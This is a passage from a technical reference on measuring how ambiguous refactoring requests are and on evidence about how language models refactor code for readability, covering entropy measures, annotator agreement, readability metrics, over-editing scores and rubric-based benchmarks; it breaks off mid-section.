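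Like semantic entropy, the result depends on the model as well as the request, and models seem to refactor differently. In *REFINE* (2026), three models all reduced code smells, which are patterns in code that suggest a design problem, but GPT-5.5 made fairly compact changes, Gemini 3.1 removed more methods, and Opus 4.8 extracted many more new ones. If three models each had one fixed design for `f`, and the three designs differed, every model's entropy would be 0, but a pool with equal numbers of programs from each would have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Pooling several models is therefore safer, and *DivAlgo* (2026) cites earlier work in which pooling increased the variety of solutions.

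### Who chooses the classes

The figure of 1.57 bits depends on the decision to sort the programs into three classes. Suppose the four programs with renamed variables all use different names. An evaluator who counts each set of names as a design gets 2.37 bits. In general, when someone divides classes into smaller ones,

H(fine) = H(coarse) + Σ pₖ Hₖ

where pₖ is the share of programs in class k and Hₖ is the entropy within that class. Here the renamed programs make up 0.4 of the total and split evenly four ways, which adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 bits. Dividing a class can never lower the entropy, and if every program gets its own class, the result is 3.32 bits for any request. A design-level entropy means little without a description of the classes.

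Sometimes the tool determines which differences count. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a study of how coding agents refactor Java programs, uses RefDiff 2.0, which detects changes to classes, interfaces and methods but not edits to single statements or local variables. The paper defends this coarse level by arguing that methods are the natural unit of refactoring and that finer edits are easy to confuse with routine maintenance. That is reasonable for whole codebases, but for `f`, a tool with the same limits would group the renamed programs and the comprehensions together as "no structural change". The split would be 7/3 and the entropy 0.88 bits, even though a reader would probably notice the choice between a loop and a comprehension first.

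Classes can also overlap, since one program may both use a comprehension and extract a helper. An evaluator can then treat each choice as a separate yes-or-no question and compute an entropy for each, which shows which choices the model makes inconsistently. These entropies shouldn't be added together, because the choices are often linked.

*Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares programs without relying on hand-chosen designs. The method cuts each program's syntax tree into small subtrees up to a fixed depth and counts how often each subtree occurs. It then compares the resulting distributions with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure with a fixed maximum. One variant ignores names, so it would treat the original `f` and its four renamed versions as identical. Another includes names and would separate them.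 The evaluator still has to decide how fine the comparison should be, but does so explicitly by choosing the variant and the depth. Song and colleagues designed the method to measure how stable a model's output is on standard coding tasks, not how ambiguous a request is.

Deciding which differences are trivial is also a judgement. In *CodeTaste*, Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from refactorings in real projects, with rules that describe the code patterns each developer introduced or removed. They had a language model discard rules that enforced an arbitrary choice, such as the exact name of a new class. On a small sample, a human expert agreed with 80% of the model's decisions. But a name may not be arbitrary when the request is about readability. It is probably safest to decide how to group the outputs before looking at them, based on differences the requester would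 care about.

### Asking people what the task is

An evaluator can also measure ambiguity without models by asking several programmers to read the request and independently write down what they would change and what they would leave alone. The evaluator then calculates how often their answers match. Suppose six of ten programmers would edit only the body of `f`, while four would also rename the function and update its callers. The chance that two randomly chosen programmers agree is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or about 47%. This method can reveal an interpretation that no model produces.

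Published studies of agreement mostly measure something slightly different, which is whether people agree that a text has a defect. They often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected if the annotators labelled independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

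In *Towards Better Requirements from the Crowd* (2025), two annotators read feature requests for open-source software. They marked each ambiguous phrase they found, wrote down its possible interpretations, and described any missing information. Each request took them 15 to 20 minutes on average. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.61 for ambiguity and 0.64 for incompleteness, which the paper calls moderate.

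*IdeaAMBIG* (2026) reports higher agreement among annotators who judged whether descriptions of research ideas were ready to implement. They agreed on 92% of the real examples (kappa 0.84) and 96% of the synthetic ones (kappa 0.92). Annotators may find it easier to agree on whether someone could start work from a description than on whether it is ambiguous, although the studies also used different texts.

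A high kappa for such labels doesn't mean the text is clear. Two annotators may both call the request about `f` ambiguous but have different edits in mind. In a collection of only vague refactoring requests, they might label every one ambiguous, and kappa would then be undefined because pₒ and pₑ would both be 1.

For refactoring, the agreement that matters is between the interpretations. Measuring it brings back the problem of classes, because someone has to decide when two written accounts describe the same task. Vague accounts would make this worse, since ten programmers could all write "make it easier to follow" and mean different things. Asking each of them which specific edits are allowed should work better. (People who agree on the task can still disagree about which output is better, which is a separate measurement.)

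### Listing what the request leaves unstated

A more detailed approach is to list requirements a user might have but did not state, then check how often a model meets each one. For `f`, the list might include "keep the function's name", "give 1.2 a name" and "add no comments that repeat the code".

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, did this for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They collected possible requirements from existing prompts, a model's suggestions about what could go wrong, and errors in the outputs of small models. After removing duplicates and overly specific items, they had three people select the important requirements, and kept 20 per task. They checked each requirement with a Python script or a model judge, and the results matched human judgements 95.6% of the time on average.

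Each prompt in the main experiment stated 10 of the 20 requirements and left out the rest. Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and found that:

- In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.
- Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case.
- Models guessed 70.7% of format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% of conditional ones, which apply to some inputs and not others.
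- The rate at which a model met a requirement varied more than twice as much between prompts when the requirement was unstated.

Compliance with unstated requirements was also more likely to drop when a developer switched model versions. It fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made the model's outputs 48% less likely to be easy to skim, on average.

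The method separates cases that have the same entropy. For example, a user might want the constant in `f` named but not mention it in the request. If the model names it every time, the user has no problem. If the model names it half the time, the user gets the desired result only by chance. If the model never names it, the outputs are consistent but all wrong for that user. Entropy would be 0 in both the first case and the last.

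But the result depends on who wrote the list. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no task has a fixed set of requirements, because users have different priorities. One reasonable user of `f` may want a comprehension and another a loop. The method therefore measures how well a model's defaults suit a particular user or team, not how ambiguous the request is in general.

Finding the requirements by reading outputs is also slow. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs and the model violates it in half of those, a reader who notices every violation must examine about 29 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one (the sampling bound from the previous section, with ε = 0.2 × 0.5). Putting the whole list into the prompt is not enough either. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 followed 98.7% of requirements stated one at a time, but with 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o followed 85.0% and Llama 3.3 followed 79.7%.

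### Asking a model for a rating

The cheapest method is to have a language model rate the ambiguity of the request. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Correctness*, include such a rating in VERA, a system that grades the reasoning models write while solving coding tasks. The scale runs from 0 to 1:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.0 | One correct answer and no design decisions |
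| 0.1–0.2 | Essentially clear, with at most trivial choices of names |
| 0.3–0.5 | Mostly clear, but one or two behaviours are missing, such as the result for an empty input |
| 0.6–0.8 | A likely main reading, but important design decisions are unstated |
| 0.9–1.0 | No single correct answer, so an experienced developer would ask questions first |

The instructions give "open-ended refactoring" as an example of the top band, so a model that follows them should rate "refactor this for readability" at 0.9 or above. That rating would only repeat the example in the instructions. The scale is also too coarse to compare open-ended refactoring requests with one another, since they would all get nearly the same rating.

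VERA uses the ambiguity rating, a, to lower the score of reasoning that ignores an ambiguity. The same model call also rates how well the reasoning handles the ambiguity, h, from 0 to 1. The adjustment is a × min(2h − 1, 0) when a is at least 0.4, and 0 otherwise. Without this adjustment, VERA's average AUROC for separating correct from incorrect reasoning fell from 0.689 to 0.676. When Li and colleagues kept the threshold of 0.4 but replaced a with 1, the AUROC stayed at 0.689. Any benefit therefore came from knowing roughly which tasks were ambiguous, and finer differences in the rating added almost nothing. Li and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same four datasets, which probably inflates the result a little.

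This is indirect evidence at best, because it tests whether the rating improves another score, not whether people would agree with the rating. One published case raises doubts about the rating. The task was to write a function that sets unspecified options for the programming language R. The model rated the task's ambiguity at 0.5, in the "mostly clear" band, though a developer could hardly begin without asking which options to set. The four datasets cover code generation, code summaries and bug detection, but not refactoring.

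### A comparison on plotting tasks

In *Identifying & Interactively Refining Ambiguous User Goals for Data Visualization Code Generation*, İnan, Sicilia and colleagues (October 2025) compared several measures of ambiguity with human labels. They used 155 plotting problems from DS-1000, a benchmark of data-science questions from Stack Overflow. As with refactoring, two plotting programs can both do what the request says and produce results that look different. For "highlight in red the x range 2 to 4", one sampled program made the highlight 30% opaque and another 50%.

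The researchers labelled the problems themselves, using three categories:

- *Semantic ambiguity*: a word or phrase has several meanings, as in "color plot".
- *Presupposition*: the request relies on a default setting without mentioning it.
- *Underspecification*: the request omits or only partly describes a setting that isn't the default, such as the position of a legend. (This is narrower than the sense used elsewhere in this reference.)

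Annotators found at least one type of ambiguity in 57% of the problems, although the creators of DS-1000 had tried to make them unambiguous. Of the ambiguous problems, 73.8% were underspecified, 23.8% had semantic ambiguity and 11.9% relied on a presupposition. Annotators agreed moderately on a sample of 25 problems (kappa = 0.587).

İnan and colleagues then defined several automatic measures. *Sampling diversity* is the number of different programs a model writes, judged by their syntax trees, and is the closest of these measures to design-level entropy. *Repeated-parameter counting* counts the function calls and settings that stay the same in every sampled program, and fewer of them are taken to mean more ambiguity. *Self-verification* uses the model's stated uncertainty about its solution. The *model rating* is the model's score for the ambiguity of the request, from 1 to 10, with or without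 the three categories in its instructions. The *optimal result gap* compares the pass rate for the original request with the pass rate for an improved version of it.

The table shows how well most of these measures predicted the human labels. The values are AUCs, the same statistic as AUROC:

| Measure | Semantic ambiguity | Underspecification | Presupposition | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verification | 0.380 | 0.399 | 0.493 | 0.424 |
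| Repeated-parameter counting | 0.450 | 0.412 | 0.466 | 0.443 |
| Optimal result gap (best version) | 0.561 | 0.494 | 0.445 | 0.500 |
| Model rating | 0.655 | 0.453 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
| Model rating with the categories | 0.585 | 0.530 | 0.622 | 0.579 |

The model that rated problems using the categories had the best average AUC, but it was a weak 0.579. On underspecification, the most common type and the one most like a vague refactoring request, it reached only 0.530. With about 65 underspecified problems out of 155, chance alone would typically move an AUC by about 0.05, so 0.530 is indistinguishable from guessing. The table has no row for sampling diversity, so the study leaves open whether variety among sampled programs predicts what people call ambiguous, which is what one would want to know about design-level entropy.

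### Comparing outputs before and after a clarification

İnan and colleagues define ambiguity as the error that better wording would remove:

ambiguity = E(U) − E(U*)

where E(U) is the model's error for the user's request U, and U* is the reasonable wording with the lowest error. Nobody knows the best wording, so they had GPT-4o write a new request after seeing the reference code, the finished plot or the tests. GPT-4o's pass@1 rose from 68.4% to 87.7% with the request based on the code, and to 81.3% with the one based on the tests. It did not change with the one based on the plot. Part of the 19-point gain from the code may come from hints about how to write the solution, and not from a clearer goal.

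This definition has the same problem as before when applied to refactoring. If E is the share of programs that fail the tests, it is 0 because all ten rewrites of `f` pass, so no clarification can reduce it. The definition works only if E also counts readable programs with the wrong design as errors, and that requires knowing which design the user wanted.

Outputs can be compared with each other without a right answer, but the comparison needs a baseline. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* reports conflict rates for programs written from clear and ambiguous versions of the same requirements. Ambiguity nearly doubled the rate among GPT-4's own programs, to 28.3%. Between different models, it raised the rate only from 51.0% to 57.3%, so most of their disagreement was present even when the requirements were clear.

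Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, turn this comparison into a formula. A model first writes several possible clarifications of a request. The evaluator adds each one to the request, samples answers, and pools them. The entropy of the pool then splits into two parts:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E_C[H(Y | X, C)]

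where X is the request, C is the clarification and Y is the output. The first part, the mutual information between output and clarification, is the uncertainty that disappears once C is known. Hou and colleagues attribute it to ambiguity. The second part is the average entropy that remains after clarification.

The ten rewrites of `f` can illustrate the split. Suppose the clarifying model proposes "only improve the names" 40% of the time and "simplify the structure" 60% of the time. After the first clarification, every program just renames variables, so the entropy is 0. After the second, half the programs use a comprehension and half extract a helper, so the entropy is 1 bit. The pool has the same 4/3/3 split as before:

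- Total: 1.57 bits
- Remaining after clarification: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.60 bits
- Removed by clarification: 1.57 − 0.60 = 0.97 bits

Hou and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on ordinary questions and instructions, not code. On AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, some of them ambiguous, the first part of the formula identified the ambiguous ones with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.550 for the model's own rating. On AmbigInst, a set of instructions with more obvious ambiguities, the scores were 0.813, 0.660 and 0.579, in the same order. Using the datasets' own clarifications instead of generated ones raised the method's AUROC to 0.898 on AmbigQA and 0.967 on AmbigInst, so its main weakness was in generating the right clarifications.

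The method has an advantage for refactoring because it can reveal ambiguity even when all ten of a model's answers to the original request use comprehensions. The clarified requests may still produce different designs.

The split between ambiguity and remaining uncertainty also depends on how detailed the clarifications are. If the clarifying model replaced "simplify the structure" with "use a comprehension" and "extract a helper", in equal shares, no entropy would remain and the whole 1.57 bits would count as ambiguity. A factual question such as "who is the president of this country?" needs no more clarification once someone names the country and the date, but one can always add another preference to a request for readability. The remaining uncertainty is also hard to interpret. Hou and colleagues treat it as an estimate of what the model doesn't know, but writing two equally good helpers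 with different names doesn't suggest that the model lacks knowledge.

### What researchers have tested on refactoring

None of the works above validates a measure of ambiguity on refactoring requests. The closest evidence comes from Thillen and colleagues' benchmark, which gave agents the same 100 refactoring tasks both as detailed descriptions, averaging 1,921 characters, and as short ones, averaging 38 characters, that named only an area to improve. The alignment score combines passing the project's tests with matching the patterns in the human developer's refactoring. The best agent scored 69.6% with the detailed descriptions, while no agent reached 8% when it worked directly from the short ones.

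Added detail changes what agents do with a refactoring task, but the difference of more than 60 points does not measure ambiguity. A model wrote the detailed descriptions after seeing the developer's changes, so they largely contain the answer. Given only the short description, an agent that chose a different but worthwhile refactoring would score as badly as one that did almost nothing. Thillen and colleagues report that agents often made minimal, insufficient changes. The score compares each output with one developer's choice and doesn't measure how much the outputs differ from each other.

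A proper validation would need refactoring requests with varying amounts of detail, from "clean this up" to a list of exact edits. Several programmers would write down which edits each request allows. The evaluator would then check whether design-level entropy, model ratings and the clarification method each rank the requests in the same order as the programmers' disagreement does. Until someone does this, a design-level entropy of 1.57 bits is best read as a measure of how much one model's rewrites vary.

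## What models do when asked to refactor for readability

Peitek and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the prompt "Refactor this code for improved readability" with 230 Java files, then had it refactor its own output four more times. The results show in detail which edits the model makes, how soon it stops making them and how often the code breaks. It is harder to judge whether the code became easier to read, because the existing measures of readability are weak.

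### The same request five times

The files came from The Algorithms, a public collection of textbook algorithms. Peitek and colleagues chose files of 50 to 200 lines that already followed good practice, so the model had little reason to change them. They also made two damaged copies of each file. In one, they replaced the comments and the names of classes, methods and variables with meaningless text. In the other, they removed the comments.

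GPT-5.1 received all three versions with each of three prompts: the general one and two that added either "especially with respect to identifier naming" or "especially with respect to comments". Each round was a separate request containing only the latest code, so the model had no record of earlier rounds. The temperature was 0. Five rounds produced 10,350 programs.

A script measured the changes by pairing each old line with its likely replacement, based on the combined similarity of their text sequences, tokens (the names, numbers and symbols that make up code) and syntax trees. It counted unpaired lines as insertions or deletions and sorted the pairs by type of change. If `f` were one of the files, replacing `r` with `result` would count as three renames, because `r` appears on three lines. New spacing would count as a syntax change, and turning `> 0` into `>= 0` as a change to the implementation.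 Comment edits and lines with several kinds of change each had their own category.

With the general prompt, these shares of lines stayed the same from one version to the next:

| Starting version | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 76% | 86% | 89% | 92% |
| Meaningless names and comments | 31% | 65% | 80% | 87% | 90% |
| No comments | 44% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 89% |

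GPT-5.1 changed more than half of the lines in the first round, even in the original files, which supposedly needed little work. New lines of code (11%) and renames (9%) were the largest categories of change. GPT-5.1 also kept moving code into new, smaller methods. Over five rounds, the average file grew from 3.1 to about 6 methods and from 56 to about 73 lines of code.

GPT-5.1 had probably seen these files in training, so Peitek and colleagues repeated the experiment with 17 files from projects created in 2025 or later, after the model's training data ended. They found the same pattern of large early changes followed by small ones, though the sample is small.

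### Repeated renaming and lost comments

The naming prompt led to far more renaming, and the renaming continued. The table gives the average share of renamed lines per round:

| Starting version | General prompt | Naming prompt | Comment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9% | 20.5% | 3.1% |
| Meaningless names and comments | 8.3% | 25.6% | 6.4% |
| No comments | 7.9% | 30.5% | 4.1% |

In the original files, GPT-5.1 was still changing names on about 20% of the lines in the later rounds. Some of these changes reversed earlier ones. For example, a variable might go from `result` to `prices` and back to `result`. Peitek and colleagues looked for such reversals by comparing each version with all earlier ones. They suggest that the model has several plausible names for the same variable and switches between them because it has no memory of its last choice.

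The naming prompt left the structure mostly alone, which is an advantage for a cautious user, and the number of methods hardly changed. The comment prompt produced most of its comment edits in the first round, but the damaged files showed signs of reversals under that prompt too.

GPT-5.1 tended to remove comments when the prompt gave no instruction about them. Inline comments, which sit beside the code they explain, fell from an average of 1.3 per file to 0.2. With the comment prompt, the model kept or added more comments overall, but inline ones remained rare.

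Deleting comments could do real damage in a case like `f`. Suppose the original had a comment explaining that `!= None` is deliberate because cancelled orders compare equal to `None`. Without it, the next editor would have no warning against changing the operator. Peitek and colleagues point out that a misleading comment can be worse than none, so some of the deletions may have helped, but their data don't separate useful comments from useless ones.

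### How often the code broke

Usable tests existed for 154 of the 230 files. Many rewrites renamed methods, so a script restored the original names as well as it could before running the tests. Peitek and colleagues then reviewed the failures by hand. Of 59,489 test runs, 58,419 passed and 1,070 (1.8%) failed because the behaviour had changed or the code did not compile.

Even the unmodified files failed some tests, apparently because the researchers' set-up handled details such as line breaks differently. One broken method can also fail many tests, so the 1.8% figure is not the rate at which GPT-5.1 introduces bugs. The change from round to round is more informative, and the pass rate fell by less than 1% each time. Most failures involved edge cases such as empty input, and a later round occasionally fixed a failure.

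The count also depends on which changes the researchers accepted as harmless. They allowed reworded error messages and a function that returned Java's general `List` type instead of the more specific `ArrayList`. Most people would probably accept these changes too, but a program that relies on the old message or type would break. Textbook algorithms also have few outside callers, so they are presumably safer to refactor than a function such as `f` in a working shop's code.

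### Does convergence show an idea of readable code?

Peitek and colleagues take the stabilisation to suggest that language models have "an internalized understanding" of an optimally readable version of code. Their main evidence is that the changes diminish and that files that start out different end up alike.

A simple tool can meet both conditions without any such understanding. A minifier, for example, shrinks code by deleting comments and shortening names. If it assigns the new names in order of appearance, it will turn all three versions of a file into the same program, and a second run will change nothing. It converges faster and more completely than GPT-5.1, but its output is much harder to read. Convergence shows that a process tends toward a particular result, but people might still dislike that result. Semantic collapse raises a similar problem, since all the samples can have the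 same wrong behaviour.

The evidence that different versions became alike is also weaker than it first appears. All three versions ended with about 73 lines of code and 6 methods, but they had also started with equal numbers, because the damage affected only names and comments. The total number of lines, which did differ at the start, settled at different levels. The similarity scores between versions changed as follows:

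| Pair of versions | Before round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original and no comments | 0.98 | about 0.87 |
| Original and meaningless | 0.85 | about 0.87 |
| Meaningless and no comments | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The three scores converged, but the average similarity fell slightly, from 0.89 to 0.87. GPT-5.1 apparently introduced about as many differences as it removed. The comparison is rough because the scores cover only pairs of changed lines, leaving out insertions and deletions. Peitek and colleagues also ran each sequence only once, so the experiment can't show whether two runs on the same file would differ by just as much. If they would, 0.87 would be as close as the versions could get.

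The naming results are evidence against the idea that a model refactors toward a single ideal version. If it consistently favoured certain names, it should stop renaming once it had used them. The continued renaming may be due to the prompt, which asked for better names each time and didn't say the model could leave the code alone. The prompt's wording clearly affected the result, because the general prompt roughly doubled the number of methods and the naming prompt hardly changed it.

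Peitek and colleagues saw the same trends in an earlier version of the study with GPT-4.1-mini and in trial runs with a smaller GPT-5.1 model, though the larger models made more changes. All of these are OpenAI models, and even if they all tend to settle down, they might not settle on the same code as each other or as other models. The evidence suggests that GPT-5.1 has strong stylistic habits, and that applying them repeatedly leaves it with less to change. The spot checks suggest that some of these habits are good, since the model replaced meaningless names with sensible ones. However, Peitek and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the final code was more readable.

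### How researchers score readability

Complexity metrics are the easiest scores to compute, because a program calculates them from the code. Cyclomatic complexity is roughly one plus the number of decisions. `f` scores 4 if the loop, the `if` and the `and` each count as a decision. If a model moves the check for missing and non-positive values into a helper function, `f` scores 3 and the helper scores 2. The highest score for any function falls from 4 to 3, but the total rises from 4 to 5, so the edit looks like an improvement by the first measure and not by the second. GPT-5.1 often splits methods, which would tend to look good on a per-method score.

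Renaming a variable or deleting a comment does not change cyclomatic complexity. Peitek and colleagues' original files would therefore score the same as the copies with meaningless names, although any programmer would notice the difference immediately.

Other scores come from models trained to predict people's ratings of code samples from surface features such as line length, indentation and the complexity of names. Buse and Weimer's 2008 model was an early example. More recent models use neural networks.

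These scores are often higher for code written by language models than for code written by people. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared model-written and human-written programs in pairs. The model's program had the higher readability score in 405 of 500 pairs from one collection and 328 of 500 from LeetCode. The score may give more weight to regular formatting than a reader would, so a higher score may not mean that the code is easier to read.

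Readability also differs from comprehension, which is whether a reader understands the code. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) sorts measures of comprehension into three kinds: people's ratings, how correctly they answer questions about what the code does, and the time they take. One common measure is the number of correct answers to three questions. Time is hard to use because it depends heavily on the reader. In data described by *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026), one time-based measure ranged from 3 to 1,649 seconds.

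### How well the scores match readers

Scalabrino and colleagues tested 121 code metrics and found that none correlated significantly with perceived or actual understanding of code, according to *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026).

Some later studies were more favourable to the metrics, but still did not show them to be reliable. *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which all the metrics correlated with understandability but had a prediction error of about 30%. It also cites a 2020 study in which cognitive complexity, a metric that penalises nested code, correlated with reading time and people's own ratings, but less well with whether they understood the code correctly. A refactoring that lowers this score may therefore make code feel easier without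 reducing misunderstandings.

Language models offer newer ways to score code, with mixed results so far. Perplexity measures how unexpected text is to a model. For single tokens, it correlates with signs of surprise in programmers' eye movements and brain activity. But *Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (2026) found that simply combining the token values across a snippet does not match how well people understand it. A model can also rate readability directly. In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), between 9.37% and 14.58% of the ratings varied when the researchers repeated them, and the paper leaves comparison with human ratings to future work. *Back to the Future* (2026) says that models' reported agreement with people varies, and that aligning automatic metrics with human judgement is an open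 challenge.

When two readers have opposite preferences, no single readability score for a piece of code can be right for both. Training a model on each person's preferences might help, but *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* (2025) reports a negative result for that approach. The researchers then examined whether inconsistency in the developers' ratings might explain the result, since a model can't learn a preference that the ratings don't reliably reflect.

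Reported agreement between annotators is sometimes high, but it can be agreement on a narrower question than which program is more readable. In the comparison of model-written and human-written programs, annotators had an average kappa of 0.84 when they identified which kinds of feature made the lower-scoring program less readable, and 0.79 when they labelled specific problems. The scores had already determined which program was worse, so the annotators were explaining that result. People could agree well on those explanations and still disagree about which of two programs they would rather maintain.

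*NRevisit* (Hao, 2025) measures one programmer at a time, so it doesn't have to assume an average reader. An eye tracker counts how often the programmer returns to each region of the code. Among 35 programmers, these counts correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with mental effort measured by scalp electrodes. That evidence is much stronger than the evidence for metrics based on the code alone, but effort isn't the same as correct understanding, and few evaluators could have someone read each of 10,350 rewrites. A more practical design would take a sample of rewrites, show some of the intended readers the original and others the rewrite, and ask both groups the same questions about what the code does.

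### How developers phrase refactoring requests

Readers differ, so a developer could help by saying what kind of readability they want. *ChatGPT for Code Refactoring* (AlOmar, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined 715 interactions in which developers used the word "refactor" with ChatGPT and linked the conversation from a public project. Developers often phrase such requests in generic terms, but an earlier study cited in the paper found that ChatGPT's replies usually state what the refactoring is for.

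In one example, a developer asked ChatGPT to revise a method called `ingest()`. ChatGPT offered a new version to improve maintainability, and that goal later appeared in the title of the developer's pull request (a proposal to merge the change into the project). The developer may have wanted maintainability from the start. But when a request doesn't name a goal, the model has to choose one, and a confident explanation can make that choice look like the developer's own.

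AlOmar and colleagues used the conversations and earlier research to write a prompt template. The developer provides the code, the language, how the project uses the code, any constraints such as keeping the interface unchanged, and at least two or three sentences about the task and its purpose. For `f`, the developer would have to state who calls the function and whether its name may change, which is most of what the original request left out. The template also includes an invitation for the model to ask about anything unclear.

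With the template, the median conversation took one turn instead of three. Prompts were not significantly longer (a median length of 4,489 against 4,017), so the kind of information apparently helped more than the amount. But the researchers wrote the new prompts after reading the original conversations to the end, so they could specify things that the developers had only worked out along the way. The comparison measured the number of turns and the length of prompts and replies, and a shorter conversation doesn't necessarily produce better code. ChatGPT also often ignored parts of the template, such as the instruction to write tests.

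Searching for "refactor" biases the sample toward developers who use that term. It misses people who write "clean this up" or "make this less ugly", and their requests may well be vaguer.

### What refactoring studies count as success

Published success rates for refactoring are hard to compare because they measure different things. Martinez, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models*, reviewed 50 peer-reviewed studies and found that the meaning of "accuracy" varied widely. The outcomes they list include:

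- 2,101 of 2,132 Java loops converted to streams, another way of processing a sequence
- a 26% reduction in cyclomatic complexity
- a similarity of 83.58% to code that people had revised
- the removal of up to 58.78% of test smells, which are signs of poorly designed test code
- an increase from 41 to 66 in the number of successful unit tests

A model could do well on any one of these measures and badly on the others. In a study of loop conversion, a model that converts every loop is a complete success, even if half the loops were easier to read before. Measuring similarity to a human revision penalises a different design that is just as good. Many of the studies report no figure for correctness, and many had no human participants.

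The review also found that 36 of the 50 studies mention no precaution against testing a model on code from its training data. Most of the datasets came from public projects, so the model may have seen both the old code and the developer's refactoring, though this doesn't prove that the results are contaminated. Java appeared in 33 of the studies and Python in 22, so the evidence is thinner for most other languages. Some newer benchmarks combine tests with rubrics to cover several of these outcomes.

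### How much of a change was necessary

None of the outcomes above penalises a model for changing too much. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, propose a measure that does. They split an agent's patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines, undo one block at a time and rerun the task's tests. If the tests still pass, the block was unneeded. The score, which they call necessity precision, is

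necessity precision = needed blocks / all blocks

They applied this to 7,660 successful patches by 18 models on SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE, and graded the developers' patches the same way. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. Most of the extra edits were tests (61%) or documentation (13%), which a reviewer might welcome. For code alone, the agents' average necessity precision was 0.887, slightly above the developers' 0.864. On DeepSWE, the figures were 0.797 and 0.785. A large patch is therefore weak evidence that an agent changed code unnecessarily.

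How agents compare with developers depends on which check is used. Goel and colleagues also tried a broader check, which counts a block as needed if undoing it changes the program's behaviour in the same way as undoing the developer's change would. By this check, agents on SWE-bench Verified were 4.5 percentage points below developers instead of 2.3 points above. The broader check uses the developer's patch as its reference, so it probably favours developers, but the ordinary tests miss some behaviour that the developer intended.

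The measure was designed for bug fixes and new features, and it gives misleading scores for refactoring. If an agent replaces the loop in `f` with a comprehension, as the user asked, the tests pass with or without the edit, so the whole refactoring counts as unneeded and scores 0. If the agent instead renames `f` and updates its callers in other files, undoing any one of those edits breaks the program, so they all count as needed and the refactoring scores 1, even though it is riskier and the user may not have wanted it.

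Goel and colleagues had a model write small test calls for blocks that the tests had marked as unneeded, and found that 89% of the blocks they checked changed the program's behaviour, for example by raising an error on a nearby input. Such a change might be desirable in a bug fix but is probably a mistake in a refactoring, so it could be useful to run the same kind of test call on the old and new versions of `f` and compare the results.

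They also asked models to justify each block of their patches and drop any they couldn't. About 66% of the dropped blocks were unneeded according to the broader check, but the models found only about 36% of all unneeded blocks. For a readability request, the equivalent would be to ask the requester, block by block, which edits they would keep. GPT-5.1 changed more than half of the lines in files that already followed good practice, and only a reader could say how many of those changes were worth reviewing.

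## Scoring open-ended changes with behaviour tests and rubrics

A test suite can't show whether a refactoring improved the code, because the original code passes too. Some newer benchmarks therefore use behaviour tests to check that nothing broke and a rubric, a list of separate yes-or-no criteria, to check that the model made the requested improvement. An unedited copy of `f` would fail the rubric, while a tidier version that drops the check for `None` might pass the rubric but fail the tests.

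### How SWE Atlas grades a refactoring

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, May 2026) applies this design to 70 refactoring tasks from open-source projects. In each one, an agent receives a description of duplicated or scattered code, or of a migration, and has to restructure the project. These tasks have on average about 18 tests and 17.4 rubric criteria each. Another 214 tasks cover writing tests and answering questions about a codebase.

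The tests run before and after the agent's change. The change fails if it breaks a relevant test that used to pass, if it fails a new test that the agent couldn't see, or if the agent edited a test file. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads the change and judges four types of criteria:

- *Code maintainability*: the agent carried out the requested restructuring, such as merging duplicate code.
- *Artifact cleanup*: the agent removed old definitions, helper functions and imports that nothing uses any more.
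- *Negative criteria*: these describe a mistake, such as breaking an interface, and the change fails if it contains one.
- *Documentation maintainability*: comments and documentation match the new code.

Criteria of the first three types are must-haves, while the documentation criteria don't affect the score. An agent solves a task only if its change passes all the tests and meets every must-have criterion.

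In one published task, the agent has to move code that collects data about requests into a separate package in k6, a tool that tests how software copes with heavy traffic. The task request gives the names and file paths of eight new interfaces, types and functions, and most of the 18 criteria check that these exist and that the old code now uses them. One criterion checks for a longer connection timeout, which is also in the task request but isn't refactoring in Fowler's sense. No criterion measures whether the new code is easy to read.

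Such interface specifications appear in 64% of the refactoring tasks, so these tasks are less open than "refactor this for readability". To check for memorised answers, Raghavendra and colleagues compared the lines added in passing solutions with those the original developer had added, dividing the number of lines in both sets by the number in at least one. For GPT-5.4, the average was 0.35 on refactoring tasks and 0.08 on test-writing tasks. This suggests that there are fewer ways to solve the refactoring tasks, though some memory of the original project could also increase the overlap.

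### What the rubric adds to the tests

If only the tests counted, every model would solve 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks. The models passed the must-have rubrics less often, by about 15 to 40 percentage points. These are the scores with each developer's own agent software:

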